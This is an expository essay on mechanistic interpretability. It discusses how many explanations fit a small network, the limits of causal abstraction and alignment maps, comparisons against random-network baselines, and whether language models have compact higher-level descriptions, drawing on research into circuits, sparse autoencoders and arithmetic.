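They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They removed neurons and connections in every combination and ran what remained as its own network. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

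They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each label had to fit the neuron's activations and the labels of the neurons that fed into it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

One neuron can have more than one label. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 1.5. The labels of the other neurons rule out some of these choices, but evidently not enough to leave only one description.

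Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "*p* or *q*, but not both" and "*p* without *q*, or *q* without *p*". They tested two algorithms and found that both could be mapped perfectly onto the network's neurons, with an IIA of 1. They found 159 such mappings across the two algorithms, even after discarding any that a broader one contained.

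The mechanical and neural accounts of the waiter's grip can both be true because they answer different questions. The explanations of the XOR network answer the same question but differ on which gates the network uses or where those gates are. Some of them could still be true together, since a network might contain two working copies of a circuit. Each copy would then pass the test on its own, but it would be a mistake to call either one *the* explanation.

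As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. The figures for circuits are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

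Networks had fewer explanations when Méloux and colleagues trained them on several tasks together. The number fell as they increased the gates a network had to compute from one to four, and then levelled off. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn an enormous number of tasks with one set of weights. It also matters that XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. But language models are vastly larger than these networks, and larger networks had more explanations.

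Another test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't reduce the candidates to one in any of these experiments. It would also be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it used one more neuron.

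### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. If any reversible function can be the map, then every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

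- It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
- Different inputs never produce exactly the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. There must be a separate coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that come in the right order, and each layer must have at least one coordinate to spare.
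- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights will almost certainly keep all its inputs distinct, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

The network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* shows how the proof works. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (10, 20, 30) as the source, the answer after a swap should be 33 if the network adds *a* and *b* first, and 51 if it adds *b* and *c* first. We can build a map that makes either algorithm look right:

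1. List all the activation vectors that the layer produces for real inputs. Give each vector new coordinates, chosen so that any one coordinate is enough to identify the input. There are always enough values to do this, because a coordinate can be any real number.
2. Let one coordinate stand for the sum *a* + *b*. It identifies the input, so it also determines the sum.
3. Copy that coordinate from the source to the base. The result is a combination that no real input produces, because one coordinate now identifies (10, 20, 30) and the others identify (1, 2, 3).
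4. Decide which activations this combination corresponds to. Nothing has settled this yet, so choose activations that make the network answer 33.

We can support the other algorithm by letting the coordinate stand for *b* + *c* and choosing activations that make the network answer 51. Only the map differs between the two cases, and it has the right answer to every possible swap built into it. If there are no limits on the map, we therefore learn nothing about how a network works from a perfect IIA. The test of economy is meant to catch this problem.

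Geiger and colleagues regard this as a stronger triviality argument than the original ones, because it survives the demand that causes and effects match.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps. They used small reversible neural networks in place of the rotation in distributed alignment search.

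They began with the hierarchical equality task. With a rotation, they again had trouble finding the two intermediate results in the third layer, but a flexible map found them almost perfectly in every layer. The apparent discovery about where the network stores this information had therefore depended on the choice of map. In a network with random weights, the most flexible map had an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

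They then studied Pythia language models, using prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned this task. Yet models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% with random weights.

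A model with random weights can't compute who receives the mango, but its activations still differ between sentences, so they carry information about the names and their order. Some activations also make the model rank "Juana" above "Kristi", and others do the opposite. During training on a million swaps, the map can learn to extract the order of the names and produce activations that lead to the right answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the model only supplies the input and converts the resulting activations into an answer.

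One sign of this is that the model answers correctly after a swap but not without one. If the base and the source are the same sentence, a swap changes nothing, because the map is reversible, and the untrained model's answers are still no better than chance. The perfect score must therefore come from swaps between different sentences. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would reveal this case, but it wouldn't help researchers choose between two algorithms for a model that can do the task.

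### What simple maps can distinguish

Simple maps distinguished trained models from untrained ones much better. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest of the four Pythia models, with 410 million parameters, through its training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end. Rotations aren't completely reliable, though, because their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they also learned some of the task.

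Changing the names also separated the models. In the main experiment, the map's training and test sets had no sentences in common, but they shared many names. When the two sets shared no names, the flexible map failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. A rotation also worked reasonably well on the trained model. Wu and colleagues' transfer tests on Alpaca had given a similar result.

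The maps that the theorem guarantees exist can be hard to learn, as Geiger and colleagues stress. In the hierarchical equality task, for instance, even flexible maps stayed near 50% accuracy when used to locate the identity of the first object. But other flexible maps generalised to new inputs, including some for algorithms that the network wasn't using.

The best evidence on this comes from networks whose algorithm was known. Let *A*, *B* and *C* each say whether two objects match. There are two ways to compute the same answer:

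(*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*)

*B* and (*A* or *C*)

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm and to store its intermediate results in chosen neurons of the second layer. They then tested both networks for both algorithms. In that layer, the results were roughly as follows:

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for the algorithm it uses | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
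| (*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*) | Rotation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*) | Flexible | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
| *B* and (*A* or *C*) | Rotation | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| *B* and (*A* or *C*) | Flexible | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the flexible maps didn't distinguish between the two algorithms. This result is a good reply to the claim that causal abstraction is always empty. But the experiment favoured simple maps, because the training had put each variable in its own neurons. It doesn't show that a rotation would find the right algorithm in a network that stored its variables in a more complicated way.

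Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss real variables, but allowing any map means they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and recommend choosing case by case. The same difficulty came up in an earlier debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from activations, and researchers never resolved it.

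Some small networks contain real variables that rotations would miss. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. Each symbol is stored as a vector whose direction represents the symbol and whose order of magnitude represents its position. If the same symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie along one line, so no rotation can separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large language model that was stored non-linearly. The circle of months isn't a clear exception, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

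Convenience is not the only reason to start with rotations. Apart from some rescaling, a transformer's layers begin by multiplying the residual stream by a weight matrix. They can therefore use information that lies along a direction immediately, but would need several steps to recover information that only a deep non-linear map can extract. So the model is more likely to be able to use a variable that a rotation finds. This is a good reason to expect linear variables, but it doesn't guarantee them.

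### Dormant pathways

A rotation can also mislead researchers. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing part of the activation space can have the predicted effect by activating a pathway the model wasn't using, which they called an interpretability illusion.

A simple made-up model has three neurons, *u*, *v* and *w*. Both *u* and *w* are 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular, and *v* is always 0. The later layers don't use *u*. They output "are" if *w* + 1.5*v* is more than 0 and "is" otherwise, so in ordinary use *w* determines the verb.

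Suppose a search returns the direction midway between *u* and *v*. For a sentence with a singular subject, we can replace the value along that direction with the value from a sentence with a plural subject. We can also delete the direction by setting the value along it to zero.

| | *u* | *v* | *w* | *w* + 1.5*v* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |
| After the swap | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | are |
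| After the deletion | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | is |

The swap and its reverse, from singular to plural, both give the predicted verb, so the IIA is 1. Yet the direction combines a neuron that has no effect with a neuron that never varies. The swap works only because it sets *v* to a value that *v* never has in ordinary use. Deleting the direction never changes the verb, but deleting *w* would leave the model unable to select a verb.

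Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues add that Wu's group defended distributed alignment search as useful for prediction and control, whatever pathway the intervention takes. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the original paper and the reply, so the disagreement may be narrower than it looks.

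In the made-up case, both sides have a point. The direction is enough for someone who only wants to switch the verb, because it works every time, but understanding how the model chooses verbs, or removing its ability to do so, requires *w*. Combining swaps with deletions distinguishes the direction from *w* here, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which combination of interventions will be enough.

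### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. In a standard analysis, the scans appeared to show brain activity linked to the task. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant by chance.

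*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with fully random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, some correlations looked significant. A simple probe could also predict the sentiment better than chance.

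A correction should remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success may not be due to chance. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in good reviews. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network has computed the sentiment or uses it.

The paper lists many other methods that have given plausible results on random networks. For example, Thomas Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable features when they trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. One likely reason is that text has a lot of structure, such as recurring words and topics, and a random network preserves much of it. A feature for legal citations could therefore reflect the text more than the model. Comparisons with random networks show how much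 of a result would have appeared without training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often lump together:

- The estimate may be noisy. For instance, it may change with the random seed or the sample of prompts.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen kind may fit badly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The measurement may not match the claim, as when a probe's accuracy is offered as evidence that a model uses a concept.

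More data and better statistics can reduce noise, but they don't help when several explanations fit equally well. The paper distinguishes two causes. Sometimes the candidate explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the same data, and the remedy is to restrict them, for example by requiring simple maps. More varied interventions are needed when the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. If a model has a backup for the component a researcher removes, the removal may change nothing, and the component will wrongly seem unimportant.

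The paper's main proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of candidate explanations, and a measure *D* of how far a candidate's answer is from the network's. The error of a candidate *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*).

The best explanation is the candidate with the lowest error, and it is identifiable if no other candidate has an equally low error. IIA fits this scheme because it equals 1 − *L* when the questions are interchange interventions and *D* is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

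People with different purposes can reasonably choose different questions, but once they have chosen, which explanation answers those questions best is a matter of fact. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, they can't make it unique by asking fewer questions, because dropping a question rules out none of the explanations that answered them all and may allow others to qualify.

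Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although it depends on a sample of input pairs and often on a search with a random starting point. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the uncertainty and listing every explanation that fits. It also recommends running the same method on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. Twenty such networks are enough for a basic test, because a trained network no different from them would have only a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of scoring highest. This requires no new training, since researchers can randomise a single block of the network or shuffle the labels.

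These precautions are sensible, and most are easy to take. However, beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. The XOR networks had all learned their task, yet nearly all of them still had many perfect explanations. A comparison with random networks can show that training produced some relevant structure, but not which of the remaining explanations describes it.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

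For some purposes, it may not matter that several explanations fit. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can write in either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is easier.

The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two forms of mechanics make the same predictions in every case, whereas two explanations of a language model may match on every prompt tested so far and differ on the next one. Two explanations may also predict the same outputs but different effects of editing the model. Such a difference matters to an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability, though not to one who only wants to know how often the model gets a verb right. Uniqueness matters even more to anyone who thinks a network really carries out one particular algorithm,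 since the evidence then has to single that algorithm out.

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network carries out any algorithm that some map links to it, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a good explanation should help them predict this.

Their example is a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child first checks whether each pair matches, the same method should work with arrows. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the variable we called "same" covered only a limited range of objects. An arbitrary map fitted to the original task gives no reason to expect any particular result with arrows.

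*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper that Joshi and colleagues published in February 2026, also connects causal evidence with generalisation. It places interpretability methods on a "causal ladder", which ranks questions from correlations, through the effects of interventions, to what would have happened in a particular case. A probe that detects plural subjects provides evidence only about correlations, the lowest level. The paper also includes a pilot study on matching the wording of claims to the strength of the evidence. Such matching would be useful even where no unique explanation is available.

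There is some evidence that simple causal variables help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in a model and then predicted how it would handle altered versions of a task. For example, one task asks whether a price falls between two limits, and the altered prompts could give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it processed the new input with the algorithm it already used. Many other algorithms would have fitted the original prompts under some map, but a map that merely had the original answers built into it would not help predict how the model handles prices in lira.

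## The objection that no compact description exists

The waiter's goal usefully summarizes what billions of his nerve cells are doing, because most of the details don't affect where his thumb goes. Some sceptics doubt that any such summary exists for a language model. If nearly every detail matters a little, any description short enough to use will leave out too much.

This doubt can take four forms, and each calls for different evidence.

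| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No higher-level units exist | Predictions keep improving as a description gets longer, with no point where extra detail stops helping | A simple variable screens off the rest of the activations |
| Units exist but change with context | A variable controls the output in one kind of text and not in another | The variable also works in tasks that played no part in finding it |
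| Units exist but people can't grasp them | A program can use a variable to predict and steer the model, but nobody can describe it | A short description predicts the model's behaviour as well as the variable does |
| Units exist but nobody can find them | Search methods miss units that engineers deliberately built into a system | The same methods recover such units reliably |

A search that finds nothing is compatible with all four claims. Predicting a model's behaviour successfully doesn't always distinguish between them either. A summary of 128 unnamed numbers, like the one Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose, might predict that behaviour well without anyone knowing what each number means.

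### Why training might produce a mass of small rules

The case that no units exist rests on four premises:

- Training rewards a model for predicting text. It gives no separate reward for tidy, reusable parts.
- The regularities in text are numerous and mostly particular. Knowing that "York" often follows "New" doesn't help with the plural of "sheep".
- A network that learns such regularities will contain a great many small rules, which overlap because they share weights.
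- No shorter description predicts what all these rules do together.

A more radical version of the argument holds that a language model has no single representation of a king for researchers to find. Kings arose from conflicts between farmers and bandits, among many other causes, but this history reaches a model only in fragments, such as a line in a chronicle, a fairy tale or a chess manual. Each fragment leaves its own trace in the weights, and nothing forces the traces to gather in one place. On this view, a model can answer questions about kings because many separate traces happen to agree.

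This objection is more plausible for weights than for activations. Several later steps in a model may need the information that a passage is about a king to predict "crown", "throne" or "his". If each step had to compute this from the text, the model would repeat the same computation several times. A single pattern of activations that all the steps use would be more efficient. That would explain how Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's answers to several different questions by replacing "France" with "China". A unit also doesn't have to be in one place, just as the temperature of a cup of tea depends on molecules throughout the cup.

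### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak, non-linear connections between them. They doubt that anyone could condense a leading model's terabytes of weights into a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte, because a model that could be described so briefly could probably have been far smaller in the first place.

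The ratio is at least a billion to one, but it is weaker evidence against a compact description than it looks. For many purposes, temperature and pressure are enough to describe a gas with far more molecules than any model has weights. A phone book may be a better comparison, because nobody can summarise its entries but one sentence can explain how to look up a number. If much of a language model's size is used to store facts, the steps that use those facts could still be fairly simple.

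Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger argument is that summaries tend to leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks lie. Dennett's striped picture of 10,000 dots shows how exceptions lengthen a description. With 1% of the dots wrong, the description takes about 800 bits. With 10% wrong, it takes about 4,700, and with a third wrong, about 9,200, which is hardly shorter than listing every dot. The stripes are equally simple in all three pictures, so finding a simple pattern in a model doesn't show that the model has a short description. We also need to know how much of the model's behaviour the pattern leaves out.

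Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded most to other kinds in a different dataset. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed responsible for a particular task, but those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Both cases support the claim that units change with context, or at least that their first labels are too broad.

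Neither case shows that models lack higher levels, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't believe that models lack them. They point out that meteorologists predict the weather without tracking molecules, and they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons. They object to trying to build explanations up from neurons and circuits. They judged the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" in May 2025, before researchers had traced how Llama-3.1-8B adds months or swapped concepts in Claude's J-space.

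### Features whose meaning depends on their use

Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a more specific criticism in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that models represent some or many features as directions in activation space, and Smith thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong version is that models represent all or nearly all features this way. Plans to make a model safe by listing and checking all its features depend on the strong version.

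Such plans also assume that each direction has one meaning, which a person could state without looking at the rest of the network. Smith gives the counterexample of a computer program that repeats a step and uses a counter to track the repetitions. When the counter reaches 7, the program has done seven repetitions, but that number may not correspond to anything in the input or the output. If a language model had such a counter, someone who read the passages that activated it most might find no pattern, even though the counter could pass all four tests for a causal unit.

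Smith also describes features in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. They played that general role in sentences with relative clauses, but the passages that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested that many had narrower roles. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary. "Plural subject" might therefore be the right label for a feature in one circuit but not in another.

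Some knowledge may not correspond to any feature. Smith borrows from Dennett the idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it had some information without storing it anywhere as a separate item. Suppose AlphaZero, a chess program, prefers one move to another after searching through long sequences of replies. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but there may be no variable that represents the reason for it, and so nothing to intervene on. This would limit what causal units can explain, but it wouldn't rule them out, because AlphaZero also computes an explicit estimate of how good a position is, and changing that estimate could change the move.

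### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct a model's activations perfectly, and some sceptics take the remaining error as a sign that the activations don't consist of features. In Leask and colleagues' study of GPT-2 Small, the error fell by about 12% on average each time the number of features doubled. If the trend continued, cutting the smallest autoencoder's error by 90% would take nearly 300 million features.

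As a description of the model, the dictionary is hardly compact. The largest autoencoder in the study needs about 151 million numbers to define its 98,304 features, which is more than the roughly 124 million weights in all of GPT-2 Small. The description of any one activation vector is still short, because only a few dozen features are active at a time.

Adding features would eventually remove the error, since an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every example it had seen. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character who has a perfect memory and gives every number its own name. Someone using these names could identify any number but would lose the system that makes arithmetic possible.

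An autoencoder may need many single-direction features to approximate a simple shape, such as a circle representing the months of the year. Persistent error is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with this method than evidence that no units exist.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* raises a different concern, that researchers may impose categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls these inscription errors. The concern bears on Anthropic's work on circuits such as the one that leads from Dallas to Austin, in which researchers grouped features by hand under labels such as "Texas".

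Replacing the "Texas" features with the ones for California changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which would be unlikely if "Texas" were only a convenient label. A bigger worry is that, according to the same paper, the method produced interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts. The other 65% might lack suitable units, or the method might have missed them.

### Two accounts of addition

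Some of the best-known evidence that models use many small rules comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including Llama3-8B. For each of the four basic operations, they found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers could explain most of Llama3-8B's performance. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns in the problem.

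One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158, the correct answer. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No neuron works out the answer alone, but their combined effect usually favours the correct one. When the researchers disabled all the neurons matched to one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of answers.

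Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and gave a much more compact account. They found that the models represent a number *a* from 0 to 99 with roughly nine coordinates. One is *a* itself. The others are its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

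cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To add *a* and *b*, a model combines their positions on these circles to get the positions for *a* + *b*, much like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark rebuilt GPT-J's activations for a number from the nine coordinates alone and inserted them into a different addition problem. The rebuilt activations raised the score of the predicted answer 86% as much as the originals did, with each measured at its best layer.

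The two accounts may describe some of the same neurons at different levels. For 36 + 28, for example, the circle of period 2 shows that the sum is even, the circle of period 5 shows that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and the circle of period 100 places it roughly in the sixties. Only 64 fits all three. Someone who looked at one neuron at a time might see a rule about even sums and another about sums in the sixties, and miss that both come from one short description.

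The compact account has gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't identify exactly how GPT-J produces the circles for the sum, and they think models may use other methods as well. The sum's coordinates mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, its nine coordinates recovered only 66% of the effect. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that the periodic features found in earlier work were only part of a more complicated mechanism. Still, a long list of small rules doesn't rule out a compact description, since a gas has a temperature even though it consists of many molecules.

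### The same skull from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network computes a pixel's colour from its position, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display those values as a picture too.

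The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. The site set no target, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The researchers then trained a network with the same architecture in the usual way, starting from random weights, to copy the skull.

The two pictures look identical, but the networks that produce them work very differently. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Changing coordinates didn't reveal any hidden order in the trained network.

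Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, and entangled because parts with different jobs interfere with each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem.

The experiment shows that ordinary training doesn't always find simple units, even when a network of the same design could have them. But the trained network had only one picture to learn and saw every pixel of it, so it never had to handle anything new. If a network had to draw 1,000 symmetrical skulls, storing both sides of each would take 2,000 half-skulls. With a mirroring rule, it would need only 1,000 half-skulls plus the rule, and the saving would grow with the number of skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce shared parts, but they leave this to future experiments.

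Kumar and colleagues also found signs of fracture in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In three trials of each problem, it always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly but always counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They point out that GPT-4 might have a single procedure for adding, or separate procedures that cover more cases.

Swapping activations between tasks can help show whether a model uses a shared procedure for them or unrelated ones. Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between sums and questions about months, and the swaps often worked, which would be surprising if Llama-3.1-8B had unrelated procedures for the two. So at least one large model has a reusable part for addition, even though nobody trained it to have one.

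Small networks can also learn very compact methods. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The transformer uses several circles at once, and a 12-hour clock shows why this helps. Suppose the right answer is 1 o'clock, and each hour's score is the cosine of its angle from there. On an ordinary clock face, 1 o'clock scores 1 and 2 o'clock scores 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. On a second face, where each hour moves the hand five times as far, 1 o'clock still scores 1, but 2 o'clock is 150 degrees away and scores −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for 2 o'clock.

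That network had only one rule to learn, whereas text contains many. The premise that training rewards only prediction is true, but it doesn't establish that reusable parts won't develop. They are most likely where one rule covers many cases, as in arithmetic and grammar. There is less reason to expect them for isolated facts.

### Simple laws above unpredictable details

The last premise was that no shorter description predicts what all the small rules do together. A coarser description of a system may be simple even if no shortcut predicts the system's details. Elementary cellular automata are the clearest examples. Each is a row of black and white cells that all change at once, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram suggested that some systems like these are computationally irreducible, meaning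 that the only way to find the thousandth row is to compute every row before it.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks obey. They tested these rules with the commuting diagram that also defines closure. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they report that this worked for rules from every class in Wolfram's classification. Some irreducible automata were predictable at the coarser level. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they point out that scientists usually need only coarse or statistical information.

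Rule 146 produces disorderly patterns. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. It is easy to check by hand that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine.

We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all three are black. After three steps, a block is full if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks were full before. This law is exact, and it depends only on which blocks are full.

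The law isn't very useful, though. In a random row, one block in eight is full. Three steps later, only one in 512 is, and after another three, about one in 33,000. The coarse description soon becomes blank while the cells keep changing. Cellular automata therefore disprove the claim that unpredictable details rule out a simple higher level, but they don't show that people can use that level to answer questions they care about.

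### What a failed search shows

Useful units might also exist but be too hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in simple feed-forward networks, which are also components of transformers. One problem they considered is finding a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network for a particular input. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible subsets of neurons, far too many to check one by one.

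Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, any method that solves every case will become explosively slower as networks get larger. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. It is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every input, which may help explain why some circuits match it on a test set but fail on other inputs.

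An easier task is to find a circuit that works, along with one neuron in it whose removal would break it. Researchers can do this by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. With 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 removals, but the circuit may still include many neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think that existing automatic methods mostly find circuits of this kind.

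These proofs concern the hardest cases, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. More importantly, a causal unit doesn't have to be a smallest circuit. We can measure the temperature of a cup of tea without finding the smallest set of molecules that keeps it hot. The proofs support the claim that some units are hard to find, but have little bearing on whether units exist.

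An experiment on a microprocessor shows more directly that a search can miss levels that exist. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* discusses this work by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip. They disabled transistors, looked for correlations between transistors and the chip's behaviour, and analysed overall patterns of activity. Disabling some transistors, for instance, stopped one video game from starting but not others, although no engineer had designed a transistor for that game. Engineers had built the chip with clear levels, from transistors to logic gates to instructions, but these methods didn't reveal them.

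Trained networks may be easier to study in this way than chips. Engineers keep a chip's levels separate so that a programmer can ignore the transistors. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to improve its output, which could tie its internal parts more closely to the things it processes. The essay notes that researchers have used methods that failed on the chip to find parts of language models that they can interpret and use to steer behaviour. However, no one tidies up the design during training. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against units in a language model, but we also have less reason to assume they exist.

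### How both objections can be right

The objection that a network has too many higher-level descriptions is compatible with the objection that it lacks a compact one. A network could have many descriptions that fit loosely, or fit only through a complicated map, and still have none that is both accurate and simple.

Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" by a majority vote among five small rules, each of which votes for "is" half the time and "are" the other half, independently of the others. The majority of any three rules predicts the verb correctly 81% of the time. There are ten ways to choose three rules, so ten descriptions fit equally well. None of them screens off the remaining details, because the other two votes can still change the verb.

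The total of all five votes predicts the verb perfectly and is easy to compute, so it could pass all four tests. A model with 100,000 unrelated rules would have far more partial descriptions, and computing the total would mean running every rule, so the total would fail the test of economy. If there were no shortcut to the total, many loose descriptions would fit this model, but no variable would pass all four tests for the model's choice of verb.

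Some of a language model's computations may have a compact description while others do not. The sum accounts for much of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months. An event's position accounts for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's answers only near the ends of a list. Gemma's answers about the middle might depend on many small rules with no useful summary, or on a simple variable that nobody has tested.

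## Which level answers which question about a language model

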